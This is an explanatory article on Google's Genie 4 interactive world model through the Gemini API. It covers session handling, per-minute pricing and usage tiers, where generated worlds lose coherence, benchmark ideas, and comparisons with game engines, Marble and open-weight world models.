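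    cancel()
```

`Client()` and `interactions.create` come from Google's documentation for the general API, while `complete()` and `cancel()` come from 凤凰网's account of the Genie 4 documentation. The plain-English lines stand for steps whose exact calls depend on the connection type. A real program would also have to attach the two closing calls to the right session.

The first call sends the drawing and the description to Google, and the courtyard appears on the client's screen. The client holds down W to walk towards the fountain, and the sound of the water should grow louder. After half a minute, the client types a request for rain at dusk. Nothing changes for a second or two, and the client can keep walking. Then the light fades and the paving turns wet.

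The client now turns around to look at the entrance, which wasn't in the drawing, so Genie 4 has to invent one. The architect should warn the client about this, because the invented entrance will look as finished as the parts that came from the drawing.

When the client clicks "Finish", the program calls `complete()` and Google's servers stop. If the client's laptop loses its connection, the architect's server detects that the signals have stopped and calls `cancel()`. To see the courtyard again in the morning sun, the client has to start a new session from the same drawing, and the invented entrance will probably be different.

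### Trying it in AI Studio

The interactive canvas in AI Studio is a good place to test whether a prompt produces a usable world, and the starter apps are working examples to learn from. The canvas also gives developers some idea of the delay at their own location, but the delay may be very different for customers in another country.

The AI Studio dashboard has shown logs of supported Interactions API calls since July 2026. If Genie 4 is among the supported models, developers could use the logs to find sessions that a program failed to close.

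### Writing a prompt

凤凰网 picks out two planning tips from Google's documentation. One is to end every session explicitly. The other is to put the important part of an experience early, because the picture is most consistent in the first 45 to 90 seconds. A guided tour should therefore start at its main attraction.

The sample prompts on Google DeepMind's page are the best guide to wording. One describes a crowned crane walking across snow under a clear sky at dusk, in "natural colors in a documentary style". Its two short sentences cover the subject, action, place, light and visual style. They don't mention the controls or tell a story, since the user will decide where to go.

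Another sample asks for a landscape of stained glass and specifies that it should be "fully three-dimensional", because most pictures of stained glass show a flat window, and if the model produced one, the user would have nowhere to walk. The same problem could arise with any style known mostly from flat images, such as a tapestry or a comic strip, so a prompt for one of these should say that the user can move through the scene.

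Sound is also worth describing briefly in the prompt, as in Google's underwater example, which ends by asking for bubbling. During the session, short instructions with one change each are probably the safest. Gemini splits complicated requests into steps and checks them in turn, so an instruction that asks for a storm, a power cut and a stranger at the door may take much longer than two seconds.

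## Who can use the API, and what does a session cost?

Any developer with a paid Gemini API account can use Genie 4, and each minute of a generated world costs about $6.05. 凤凰网 reported this on 20 November 2026, the day after the launch, and took the prices from Google's official pricing.

### Who qualifies

The title of Google's announcement, "Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API", doesn't make clear whether the model is a preview or a finished product. Google can change or withdraw a preview at shorter notice. Genie 4 could be a preview even if any developer can buy access, since in August 2026 Google was selling its video generator Omni Flash to any paying developer and still called it a preview. That model's identifier, `gemini-omni-flash-preview`, included the word, so checking the identifier in AI Studio may show whether Genie 4 is a preview too.

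The launch coverage doesn't name the countries where developers can buy access. Genie 4 runs only from data centres in the United States, but developers elsewhere may still be allowed to use it. A developer in Mumbai, for example, might be able to open sessions but find them too slow to sell. The first place to check is Google's list of countries for the Gemini API as a whole.

The Gemini API's general terms are the best guide to age limits. In 2025 they required developers to be at least 18 and banned apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. If the same terms cover Genie 4, a developer could not sell schools a simulation of ancient Rome for pupils to explore by themselves.

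Google's consumer plans, AI Pro and Ultra, do not include API access, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing*. Developers pay separately for what they use. Google says it does not use paying API customers' content to improve its products.

Large companies often buy Google's models through Google Cloud, its computing rental division. The launch coverage mentions only the Gemini API and AI Studio, so it is unclear whether Cloud also sells Genie 4. It would not be surprising if it did, since eesel's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* found the newer version of Omni Flash on both of Google's price lists at identical rates. Google's enterprise plan can include volume discounts and reserved capacity, which would both be useful for a model this expensive.

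### Tiers and daily limits

Google sorts paying accounts into tiers, and higher tiers allow more use. The first two rows of this table give the limits 凤凰网 reported for Genie 4. The other two rows follow from those limits if each request starts one two-minute session, the longest Google allows.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions at the same time | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Requests per day | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
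| Most play per day | 100 minutes | 500 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
| Cost of that much play | $605 | $3,024 | $12,096 |

It is not clear what counts as a request. If each typed instruction counts, in addition to starting the world, a session with four changes uses five requests, and a Tier 1 developer could run only ten such sessions a day.

Under Google's 2025 rules, a developer reached Tier 1 by linking a billing account, Tier 2 after spending $250 in total, and Tier 3 after spending $1,000 in total. Tiers 2 and 3 also required at least 30 days to have passed since a successful payment.

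If those thresholds still apply, a Genie 4 developer would reach the $250 spending requirement after only 41 minutes of use. The 30-day requirement would be the main obstacle, so a studio planning a public demonstration would need to open its account well ahead.

The thresholds may have changed, because Google has since reworked its billing. According to the *gemini api pricing guide* (2026), Google introduced mandatory spending caps for every tier on 1 April 2026, along with prepaid billing for new accounts. A cap limits how much a faulty program can spend, but it could also cut off a working one, so developers may want to check their remaining allowance before a demonstration.

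### How the price works

凤凰网 gives three rates for Genie 4, each per million tokens:

- $1.50 for text and reference images that the developer sends
- $9 for text that comes back
- $17.50 for video with stereo sound

Nearly all of the bill comes from the video. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, and there are 24 frames in a second:

```
240 tokens x 24 frames          = 5,760 tokens per second
5,760 x $17.50 / 1,000,000      = $0.1008 per second
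$0.1008 x 60                    = $6.05 per minute
$6.048 x 60                     = $363 per hour
```

(Nobody can buy the hour in one piece. It would take 30 sessions of two minutes, each starting a new world.)

The written prompt adds very little to the cost of a session. Puter estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word description is about 1,000 tokens and costs 0.15 cents, while a single frame of video costs 0.42 cents. Shortening a prompt therefore saves almost nothing, and a longer one that prevents a failed session saves far more than it costs.

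Text output should also add little to the cost, although it is unclear what it covers. For Omni Flash, the $9 rate includes "thinking" tokens, which a model produces while it reasons. Google might charge for Gemini's planning in a Genie 4 session the same way. Even 10,000 tokens of planning would cost nine cents, less than the price of one second of video.

### Three example bills

A full two-minute session costs $12.10, and a 90-second session costs $9.07. The last 30 seconds of a full session fall outside the 45 to 90 seconds in which Google says the picture stays most consistent.

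Suppose a small studio shows a prototype to 100 people for one minute each. The video would cost $605. A Tier 1 account would reach its daily request limit after 50 visitors. A Tier 2 account could take five people at a time and finish in 20 rounds, or a little over 20 minutes if each group is ready when the previous one finishes. Testing the prototype beforehand with 50 one-minute runs would add $302.

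The third bill is for a session that nobody is watching. If a visitor opens a world, looks around for 20 seconds and closes the browser tab, those 20 seconds cost $2.02. Unless the developer's program calls `complete()` or `cancel()`, the session can run on for the remaining 100 seconds, adding $10.08. If all 100 people in the studio's demonstration closed the tab after their minute and their sessions ran for the full 120 seconds, the bill would double to $1,210.

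An abandoned session probably also counts towards the limit on simultaneous sessions. On Tier 1, two visitors who close their tabs could then block everyone else for up to two minutes. If the server detected the closed tab and cancelled the session within five seconds, the waste would fall to about 50 cents a visitor.

### Compared with ordinary video

A minute of video from Omni Flash costs almost the same as a minute of Genie 4. Google's August 2026 price list gives Omni Flash the same three rates per million tokens that 凤凰网 reported for Genie 4. Omni Flash uses 5,792 tokens per second of 720p video, which comes to $6.08 a minute. Because Google built Genie 4 partly on Omni, the matching rates make 凤凰网's figures more believable. The slightly different token count suggests that the site did not just copy the wrong entry. The three-cent difference may not be real, since the Genie 4 figure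 counts only frames and a few extra tokens for sound would close the gap.

A single Omni Flash clip could last at most 10 seconds and cost a little over $1, according to Kira's *Gemini Omni Flash pricing* (July 2026), so a minute of video meant joining six clips. With Omni 1.1 Flash, developers can make longer videos by extending a clip 10 seconds at a time, according to the AI vendor Atlas Cloud. They can also preview a clip at 360p for about $2 a minute, a third of the 720p price, and pay for full quality only once they like the result. There are no reports of a cheaper preview mode for Genie 4.

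The larger difference is that Omni produces a file, which can be reused. A company that pays $6.08 for a one-minute film can show it to any number of people without paying Google again. Genie 4 generates each minute for one person at the controls, so a minute each for 100 people costs $605, and for a million people it would cost about $6 million. The extra money lets each visitor choose where to go, so a film is the better purchase if visitors would be content to watch.

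A middle option is for one person to steer while everyone else watches. A presenter could lead an audience of 100 through a generated city, accept their suggestions for the weather, and pay for a single session.

### Compared with a Project Genie subscription

Project Genie charges by the month. An Ultra subscription includes both Genie 4 and the longer Genie 3 sessions, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). The subscription also covers Google services unrelated to Genie.

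Google launched the Ultra plan in the United States in May 2025 at $249.99 a month, with half off for the first three months, and may have changed the price since. At Genie 4's API price, $249.99 would buy 41 minutes, and the discounted fee would buy just under 21. A subscriber who plays 21 two-minute sessions in a month therefore gets more time than the full 2025 fee would buy through the API.

It is unclear whether Google lets subscribers play that much. According to Google's help page from before the Genie 4 release, worlds in Project Genie do not use AI credits, the allowance that subscribers use for other tools, but there may be a queue at busy times. Those rules were for Genie 3, and Google may limit the new model more tightly.

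The subscription is cheaper for someone who only wants to explore. The reason to pay API prices is to put a world inside another product, which the subscription doesn't allow. A developer who already subscribes to Ultra could still save money by trying out ideas in Project Genie first. The app has its own steps for preparing a world, so the results may not carry over exactly, but an idea that is dull there will probably also be dull through the API, which costs ten cents a second.

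An hour a month in Genie 4 would cost a subscriber $363 at API rates, well above the subscription's 2025 price. Either the model costs much less to run than Google charges for the API, or Google expects most subscribers to play very little, or it is willing to lose money on those who play a lot. Google has not published its costs, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Paying for every minute of play

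With Genie 4, the customers who play the most cost the developer the most. Someone who plays for 20 minutes a day would cost the developer about $3,630 in a 30-day month. In a conventional game, the player's own computer or console draws the world, so another hour of play costs the developer almost nothing. This is why a studio can sell a game once and let people play it for years.

Subscriptions and ads don't come close to covering this cost. A $10 monthly subscription pays for 99 seconds. At $20 per thousand views, an ad earns two cents per view, enough for a fifth of a second. A developer could sell play by the minute, but if an app store kept 30 percent, the developer would have to charge $8.64 a minute to break even.

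Free trials are risky for the same reason. If 1,000 curious visitors each try a world for 30 seconds, the developer owes $3,024, even if none of them buys anything. Those sessions would also use up a Tier 3 account's daily requests. An open trial page needs a limit per visitor and some protection against automated traffic, because someone could run a script that keeps starting sessions without paying for them.

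Genie 4 makes more sense where a minute or two is enough to be valuable. An architect can easily afford $12.10 to walk a client through a courtyard. A game studio that spends $50 on eight rough versions of an idea may avoid a week of work on the wrong one. A museum could include one minute in the price of a ticket if the ticket costs much more than $6. A full-price $60 game could also include one generated minute, but this would take a tenth of its revenue.

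Developers can reduce their costs a little through careful design, though the price of a minute of active play stays the same. A program can show its menus and instructions before it opens the session, to avoid paying ten cents a second while people read them. It can end a session when the player has not touched a key for ten seconds, and it can offer a recording to anyone who wants to see the world again.

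That price would have to fall a long way to suit ordinary games. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and plays for ten hours. Even at 1.7 cents a minute, about a 360th of the present rate, the API fees would use up the whole subscription and leave nothing for staff or profit. AI prices fall over time, but not on a schedule a business can plan around. Omni 1.1 Flash kept its predecessor's token prices. On 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's text models, doubled from $2 to $4 per million input tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

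## How long do the worlds hold together, and where do they break?

Developers pay ten cents a second. How many of those seconds are usable depends mostly on coherence, meaning how well a world keeps its objects, layout and look as the session goes on.

### How long a session lasts

Google gives different figures for how long Genie 4 can run. Google DeepMind's product page says the model supports "around a minute of continuous interaction". According to 凤凰网, the developer documentation allows 120 seconds but says that both the picture and the objects hold up best in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

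The figures are mostly consistent if 120 seconds is when Google's servers stop and 45 to 90 seconds is how long the quality holds up. "Around a minute" falls inside that range.

When Gangwar reported two minutes of consistency in October, he probably meant the length of a session rather than the model's memory. Either is possible, since Genie 3 had a limit of about a minute on both. But if he meant the memory, Genie 4's memory should cover everything in a full session, and the documentation's warning that objects become less reliable after 90 seconds at most would be odd.

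The product page's one-minute figure may also be out of date. Google has edited the page since the October announcement to mention the API, but the safety passage still describes a preview for trusted testers "before we release the model more broadly". Either way, a developer can count on about one minute of good quality, but not two.

凤凰网 doesn't report what determines where a given world falls in the range of 45 to 90 seconds. Google's list of weaknesses gives some idea, since it includes damage from moving around and from making complicated edits. A world should hold together longer for a user who watches a rowing boat on a pond than for one who runs through a crowded station and keeps asking for changes.

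Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie can now last three minutes, longer than sessions with Genie 4. The limit was originally 60 seconds, which Gizmodo attributed in January 2026 to the processing power that a generated world needs.

The session limits don't show that Genie 3's worlds hold together better than Genie 4's, because a limit depends on what the company is willing to spend as well as on what the model can do. Genie 4 also generates sound and has Gemini models running alongside it. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to run the same prompt in both and look at the same second of each.

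### Drifting details and lost objects

Google DeepMind lists coherence first among Genie 4's limitations, saying that visual details and objects can shift as a simulation runs. Google's summary of the API release, however, invites developers to "generate coherent environments".

Some of this is visible in Google's own launch footage. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected three cases that viewers had pointed out on the discussion site Hacker News:

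- In a dragon race, a second castle appears as the camera moves. Google's published prompt asks for "a huge castle".
- A castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40 in the video.
- In a scene of two lovers on a motorcycle in Hong Kong, a rider who starts without a helmet later has one.

The helmet is the most informative of these, because the prompt explicitly describes the man driving as wearing none. The woman behind him is described as wearing an open-face helmet, and their faces as overlapping in the frame. The model may have moved the woman's helmet to the man, which would be a different kind of error from forgetting.

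Popular AI rightly calls these viewers' observations and not a controlled test. They don't tell us how often such errors happen. But Google chose this footage to show the model at its best, so ordinary sessions probably contain more of them. The tower is also a warning about the 45-to-90-second window, since it changed shape within 11 seconds of video. (Those 11 seconds may have been longer in the original session, because Google shortened its demonstration sequences.)

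Popular AI argues that these errors can't show whether Genie 4 represents the castle as a solid, three-dimensional object, because nobody outside Google knows enough about the model's internal workings. That seems right. A person who has walked around a real castle can know its layout well and still misremember whether one tower was round, and something similar could be true of Genie 4. The answer makes little difference to a game designer, because the tower changes either way.

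The wording of Google's sample prompts also suggests where the worlds break. The underwater prompt asks for "exactly two axolotls, no more" and ends with an instruction not to mix species or add legs. The prompt for the stained-glass landscape states several times that everything must stay glass, then names the grass, the water and the sky individually. People who write prompts for image models often add such warnings out of habit, but the one about legs is so specific that its writer had probably seen generated axolotls with extra legs.

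Edits make a world less consistent. Suppose a user opens a session in a market square, then asks for rain, then a fruit stall, then a dog asleep under the stall. The opening description contains none of these, so the model has to carry all three forward from recent frames and instructions. Each new request can also change something the user wanted to keep. The stall might come back with different fruit, or the paving might dry out while the rain is still falling. An app that needs a dog under a stall should therefore put both in the opening description and save live edits for things that have to happen during the session.

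### Several characters at once

Google DeepMind says that complex interactions between users, independent agents and shared environments remain a research challenge. A scene on its page, set on a rural Japanese railway platform in the 1980s, is a good place to see the difficulty. The prompt asks for a dense crowd of passengers who stand, walk and board with luggage, and one railway inspector in a navy uniform.

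If a passenger with a red suitcase walks behind the inspector, the same person has to come out on the other side a second later with the same suitcase. Popular AI points out that another believable commuter isn't enough if the original one has in effect vanished. In a crowd, such swaps could happen constantly without a casual viewer noticing, but they would ruin a detective game in which the player has to follow the suitcase.

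Characters who affect each other are even harder to simulate. If the inspector hands a ticket back to a passenger, the ticket has to move from one hand to the other, and the characters' later behaviour should reflect who has it. Genie 4 can track the ticket only through the picture, where it is a few pale pixels that a sleeve can easily cover.

Adding a second human player would also be a problem, because each player needs a separate view of the same platform, and both views have to agree about where the suitcase is. Two sessions started from the same prompt would produce similar platforms with different passengers. The players could share one video and take turns at the controls, but then they wouldn't have separate views.

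### Real places

Google DeepMind says Genie 4 cannot reproduce real locations "with perfect accuracy", a description that could cover errors as small as a wrong shade of paint or as large as a missing street.

One of Google's demonstrations begins at the Royal Opera House just after a show, with the user as a member of the audience. The published prompt is two short sentences and doesn't describe the building, so the model must supply the balconies, staircases and exits from what it learned in training. The result may well feel like the Royal Opera House to someone who has never been there, but an usher would be a much better judge of its accuracy. Because the layout could be wrong, nobody should use the simulation to plan an evacuation.

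A photograph helps the model only with what it shows. The clearest account of this, in Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026), concerns the older model. A writer gave Genie 3 a photograph of migrant workers that Dorothea Lange took during the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, and within seconds was walking towards a shack in the generated world. The model had already filled the area behind the camera, which the photograph doesn't show, with a dusty landscape in the right style for the period.

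The invented part matched the real part so well that it looked like more documentation of the same place. A visible boundary between the two would have been safer. Google aims to make Genie 4 more realistic than Genie 3, so the problem is likely to grow unless Google has found a way to mark that boundary.

### Signs and other text

Google DeepMind says that the model often produces legible text only when the words are in the "input world description". If the description mentions a bakery with a sign that reads "Rosa's", the sign has a fair chance of being readable. If the model adds a pharmacy next door, that sign will probably have only letter-like shapes.

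Google seems to avoid the problem in its own demonstrations. The prompt for an illustrated city street forbids readable text on buildings, shop signs, billboards and posters, as well as "visible lettering of any kind". The missing text is easier to overlook in a drawing than it would be in a real street.

This limits some obvious uses, such as a language-learning app with a street full of French shop signs or a training exercise that depends on a warning label. The developer can write the few most important words into the opening description. For anything longer, it is safer to have the program print the text over the video, like subtitles. The text will be sharp and correct, but it will stay in one place on the screen while the world moves behind it.

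### Sound

Audio accuracy is the vaguest entry in Google's list, because Google doesn't explain what goes wrong. Accuracy could mean that the right sound occurs at the right moment, that a voice stays the same, or that a character says something sensible.

One of Google's scenes would test several of these together. A man in a brown suit plays a saxophone on a platform in a misty lake, and the prompt specifies natural finger movements, realistic saxophone sound and no other music. Most people would be satisfied if it sounded roughly like a saxophone and stopped when he lowered the instrument. A saxophonist would also notice whether his fingers matched the notes. The camera can move freely over the lake, so the music should also fade with distance and shift from one ear to the other as the view turns.

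All three errors in Popular AI's collection are visual. This may only reflect where people looked, since pausing a video to compare two frames is easier than comparing two splashes.

### Hands-on tests

There is still little independent testing of Genie 4. Gangwar wrote when only trusted testers had access and relied on Google's statements, and 凤凰网 reported on documents and prices. Popular AI studied the launch footage and mentions a video about scale, consistency and the limits of interaction by Tim Simmons of *Theoretically Media*, who had early access, but it doesn't report his results.

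People tested Genie 3 more widely than Genie 4. When Project Genie opened in January 2026, Gizmodo found that some users complained of lag. Others were delighted, including Justine Moore, who had early access, tried dozens of prompts and wrote that it was unlike any real-time world model she had used. Both reactions are believable, because a world can look astonishing in a recorded clip and still be annoying to steer. It would take new tests to show whether either applies to Genie 4.

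### How researchers measure a generated world

Anecdotes can show that a model makes a certain mistake. To measure how often it does, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests they can run on many models. Two benchmarks from 2025 cover most of what matters here, though both mainly test systems that produce finished clips or scenes.

WorldScore, from Stanford researchers led by Haoyi Duan, measures coherence and control. It has 3,000 test cases, each with a starting scene, a description of what should come next and a path for the camera to follow. Software estimates the camera's actual path from the finished video and compares it with the requested one. It also checks whether surfaces keep their shape and position from one frame to the next, and for moving scenes it scores the motion. Of the 19 models Duan's team tested, those that build a 3D scene followed the camera path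 much better than the video generators did, but couldn't produce moving worlds.

Physics-IQ measures physical plausibility. Saman Motamed and colleagues at the research institute INSAIT and Google DeepMind filmed 66 real events from three angles, with subjects ranging from fluids to magnets. A model is given the beginning of an event and must generate the next five seconds. The score depends on whether movement happens in the right place, at the right time and in the right amount. Real events never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A score of 100 means that a model's video matches the first take as well as the second take does.

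The best model scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones in a separate test. Those models are old, so their scores have little bearing on current systems. But the gap between looking real and behaving correctly still matters, because nearly all the public evidence about Genie 4's physics is clips that look real.

Popular AI notes that a believable burst in Google's single watermelon clip can't show whether mass and force stay consistent over hundreds of variations. The prompt also mentions droplets in slow motion, so a viewer can't check how fast they fall. In another scene, a robot arm releases liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks, which real pipettes don't normally do. The prompt asked for the sparks, so the clip tests whether the model follows instructions, not whether it simulates chemistry correctly.

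Neither benchmark's paper includes Genie 4, which came out more than a year later. Popular AI found no reproducible physics benchmark among Google's launch examples.

Outsiders could now run such tests. Physics-IQ would need 198 five-second runs, one for each event at each angle, with the opening frame as the reference image and no keyboard input. At API prices the video would cost about $100. A developer on the lowest paid tier would need four days because of the daily request limit.

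Neither benchmark tests what happens when a user walks away and comes back, which is where Genie 4 seems weakest. Popular AI suggests placing an object behind a wall, leaving, and returning to check whether the same object is in the same place. A tester could do this with a red suitcase, staying away for 10, 30, 60 or 90 seconds and running the test 20 times at each length. If each session lasted ten seconds longer than the time away, the 80 sessions would cost about $464. A person would have to check the results by eye, because the model doesn't supply a list of objects to compare them with.

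Twenty runs would give only a rough estimate. If the suitcase survived in 15 of them, the true survival rate could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent. But twenty runs would be enough to reveal any steep fall in that rate between 30 and 90 seconds, and so to check Google's advice about the first 45 to 90 seconds.

The controls need a separate test. The tester could hold the left arrow for one second near the start of a session and again near the end, then measure how far the view turned each time with the kind of software WorldScore uses. If the two angles differ a lot, players will find the world harder to steer the longer they stay in it, even if the scenery stays consistent.

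## What have people built with Genie 4, and when would another tool serve better?

Most of the Genie 4 worlds shown publicly are Google's own demonstrations. Outside developers have had the API for 16 days, and the launch coverage doesn't mention any products that run on it.

### Before the API opened

In October only trusted testers could use the model. Google DeepMind thanks them on its product page but doesn't name them or say whether they made any of the recordings there. The recordings come from live sessions in which someone steered with a keyboard, a mouse and typed prompts. Google shortened the recordings, which are demonstrations and not part of any named film, game or course.

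Film was one of the main uses Google had in mind. gen-ai.news reported in October that Google was offering Genie 4 for pre-visualization, the rough moving draft of a scene that a director makes before anyone builds a set or hires a crew. The closest example on DeepMind's page follows an extravagantly dressed man through the narrow backstage corridors of a musical theatre, while performers put on make-up and hurry past him to the stage. The prompt specifies a handheld camera "walking alongside and behind him".

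A director could use this to learn in an afternoon whether the scene is better from behind the man, where the audience discovers each room as he does, or from beside him, where they can see his face. An artist would have to draw both versions for a storyboard, but in Genie 4 the director can walk through both and keep the recordings. The corridor has no measured width, though, so the crew can't use the recording to check whether a real camera would fit between the costume racks. A second run may also put the racks somewhere else.

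The clearest game idea on the page is a ski run seen through the skier's eyes. The prompt describes a realistic mountain with a "subtle game-inspired interface layer" of arrows, route markers and coin-like targets. The coins are only images. Genie 4 may draw one vanishing as the skier passes through it, but nothing adds a point to a score. Separate software would have to keep score and handle cases where the model draws a coin the skier can't reach.

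For design, one scene shows a long stream of pink satin winding through a hilltop meadow and lifting in the wind. An artist could use a similar scene to give a client a good sense of a proposed outdoor installation, but not to work out how much satin to buy. The page has no classroom project, although Google lists interactive learning among the future uses.

Tim Simmons's early-access video is a review and not a project, but for a developer it may be more useful than another polished clip.

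### Google's starter apps

Google released its starter apps in AI Studio together with the API. 凤凰网 mentions them without naming them or describing what they do. They are teaching examples, so they don't show whether customers want generated worlds. They are useful for their code, which lets a developer start with the world itself instead of the API connection.

### Since 19 November

Little has been published so far about what outside developers have built with Genie 4. 凤凰网's report, published within a day of the launch, covers prices, delays and limits but no outside apps. In its announcement, Google invites developers to build with the model but doesn't showcase finished work.

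This is weak evidence about what developers are doing. Small experiments usually appear first in code repositories, forum posts and hackathon entries, and news sites cover few of them. Price also makes Genie 4 experiments hard to see. The maker of a public demo pays for every minute that strangers play, so many early projects will probably be shared as recordings instead.

A recording doesn't show what a buyer most needs to know: how long the view took to respond, how many runs the maker threw away, and what the world looked like after the clip ended.

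### One level, three tools

Suppose a designer is choosing between Genie 4 and other tools to make a walkable draft of a game level set in a flooded monastery. The player enters through a gate, wades across a courtyard, finds a key in the bell tower and uses it to open the crypt.

With Genie 4, the designer writes a description and a few minutes later can walk through the water in the generated world, with bells and dripping in the background.

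In a game engine such as Unity, Unreal or Godot, designers usually begin with a greybox, a version of the level made from plain blocks. A tall block might stand for a tower and a flat blue sheet for water. The greybox is ugly, but players can walk around it and designers can measure everything in it.

Marble takes a third approach. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released it in November 2025. Marble turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a scene that the user can keep and export as Gaussian splats or as a mesh, the surface of joined triangles that game engines normally use. A designer would then load the monastery into an engine and add the player, the key and the door.

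| | Genie 4 | Game engine | Marble plus an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walk through the level | Minutes | Often hours, with plain blocks | Minutes for the scene, longer to make it playable |
| Rules | Described in text, not guaranteed | Exact | Exact, once someone adds them in the engine |
| Saving and reloading | Video, prompts and inputs only | The level and the player's progress | The scene, with progress saved by the engine |
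| Multiplayer | One generated view per session | Yes, with networking code | Yes, with networking code |
| Cost of the draft | $6.05 a minute | Often no licence fee, plus labour | About $1.40 a scene on a 2025 plan, plus labour |

The crypt door is a good test of control. In a game engine, the program stores whether the player has the key, and without it the door stays shut no matter how many times the player pushes. Genie 4 instead predicts the next frame when someone pushes a door, and in most of the footage it could have learned from, doors open. Describing the door as locked makes it more likely to stay shut but doesn't guarantee it.

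*Game Worlds on Tap* raised the same problem about Genie 2, noting that developers couldn't control a game's physics or mechanics. Genie 4 accepts far more instructions than Genie 2 did, and Gemini checks whether requested events have happened, so the designer has more influence over the door. But for the puzzle to work, the door must always stay locked until the player has the key, because a player who gets into the crypt without it has skipped the level.

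Distance is the other difficulty, and for a first draft it may matter more than the door. Level designers want to know whether the player can see the tower from the gate, and whether the walk across the courtyard is long enough to be tense without becoming dull. In a greybox, the designer can time the walk at 20 seconds, move the tower ten metres closer and time it again, with the rest of the level unchanged. If the designer asks Genie 4 for a closer tower, the new monastery may also have a different courtyard, so the designer couldn't tell how much of the difference came from moving the tower.

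Sessions are also limited to two minutes, so if the whole route takes five minutes, nobody can walk it from the gate to the crypt in one run. The designer could generate the courtyard, tower and crypt separately, but would learn nothing about how they connect.

Multiplayer is hardest for Genie 4 because the players have no shared scene. In a game engine, each player's computer has the same level file, so the computers only have to exchange changes, such as a player's position or an open door. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations* reported that DeepMind was still experimenting with ways for several AI agents to interact in a shared environment. The problem remains open in Genie 4, so an engine is the better choice for anyone who wants two friends to explore the monastery together this year.

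The costs are closer than the table suggests, because labour matters more than fees. Ten one-minute attempts in Genie 4 would cost about $60. Godot is free, and Unreal charges no royalty until a game has earned $1 million, but three hours of a designer's time on a greybox costs $150 at $50 an hour. AI coding assistants can write the script that places the blocks, which reduces Genie 4's speed advantage. Marble's $35 monthly plan included 25 scenes at launch and was its cheapest plan with commercial rights. Those prices are a year old and may have changed.

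Marble has its own drawbacks. Its scenes are mostly still, so the developer has to animate the water. The crypt door may also be part of the same surface as the wall around it, in which case someone has to cut it out or put a separate door in front before it can open. However, Marble's Chisel tool lets the user place simple walls and boxes and then describe how the result should look. This is close to greyboxing, and it gives the designer more control over the layout than a written prompt can.

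For this level, a greybox is the best first draft, because the key and the walk make it a game. Genie 4 is better earlier, when the team is still deciding between a flooded monastery and a burning one. They could spend a minute in each for $12 and throw both away. Once they have chosen, they could give Marble a good frame from the session as a reference picture and get a scene they can reopen the next day. They would have to check the parts that were out of view, since Marble would generate those from scratch.

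### Models that developers can run themselves

Genie 4 also has competitors that generate worlds in real time. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model has learned), so anyone with suitable hardware can run those models.

One is Matrix-Game 2.0, which the Chinese company Skywork AI released in August 2025. Skywork trained it on about 1,200 hours of video from Grand Theft Auto V and scenes made in Unreal Engine, along with a record of the controls. The user supplies a starting picture and steers with a keyboard and mouse. Skywork reported 25 frames per second on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

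The picture is 640 by 352 pixels, about a quarter as many as Genie 4's. The model also has no sound and takes no written instructions, so a user can't ask for rain halfway through. Skywork has had more than a year to improve on this version, so its newest model is worth checking before ruling Skywork out.

Running a model oneself can be much cheaper. If a developer can rent an H100 for $5 an hour, a minute of play costs about eight cents, compared with $6.05 for Genie 4. The developer pays for the whole hour even if nobody plays, but 50 seconds of Genie 4 costs as much as that hour. The open model is the better choice for a test that needs hundreds of short runs and for which a small, silent picture is good enough.

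It also avoids Genie 4's problem with distance, because Google serves Genie 4 only from the United States, whereas a studio in Mumbai could rent a chip in India. The studio could train the model further on its own artwork, and it wouldn't have to stop after two minutes, though the picture might well fall apart before then. But the studio would have to maintain the servers and provide its own safety filters.

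LingBot-World is more ambitious. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by China's Ant Group, released it in January 2026 and published the weights. Robbyant reported that it could keep a scene consistent for minutes and respond in under a second while producing 16 frames per second. Genie 4 has a higher frame rate and probably a shorter delay. Robbyant and Google each tested their own system under different conditions, so a studio that cares about the difference should try both with the same starting image.

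### The argument among game developers

The Game Developers Conference surveyed about 2,300 people in the game industry for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* report, and 52 percent thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30 percent a year earlier and 18 percent the year before that. Only 7 percent thought the effect was positive. The survey predates Genie 4 and covers all generative AI, including chatbots and image generators, so it doesn't measure opinions of Genie 4 itself.

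The day after Google opened Project Genie to the public in January 2026, shares in the game companies Unity, Roblox and Take-Two fell sharply, with Unity losing more than a fifth of its value. Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, replied that the output of world models is too unpredictable for games that must give players the same experience each time. He suggested that developers could turn the generated video into a scene in Unity, where they control what happens.

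Bromberg has a stake in this answer because Unity sells a game engine, but he is right about the monastery door. The falling share prices show that investors feared a replacement for game engines, which goes far beyond Google's pitch of Genie 4 for prototypes.

The case for using these tools in early drafts is more modest. Most drafts are discarded, so it matters less if a castle tower changes shape, provided the team learns something before it does. There is some evidence that developers work this way. In the same survey, 36 percent of respondents said they used generative AI in their jobs. Of those users, 35 percent, or roughly one in eight of everyone surveyed, said they used it for prototyping, while 5 percent used it for features that players see.

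A studio can use generative AI without saving much time. Swen Vincke, who runs Larian Studios, the maker of Baldur's Gate 3, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that his studio used it to explore ideas and help with early concept art, but that it hadn't made the work much more efficient. Many players and artists objected, and in January 2026 Larian said it would stop using generative AI for concept art. If a studio's audience objects to generative AI, a faster first draft may not be worth the dispute.

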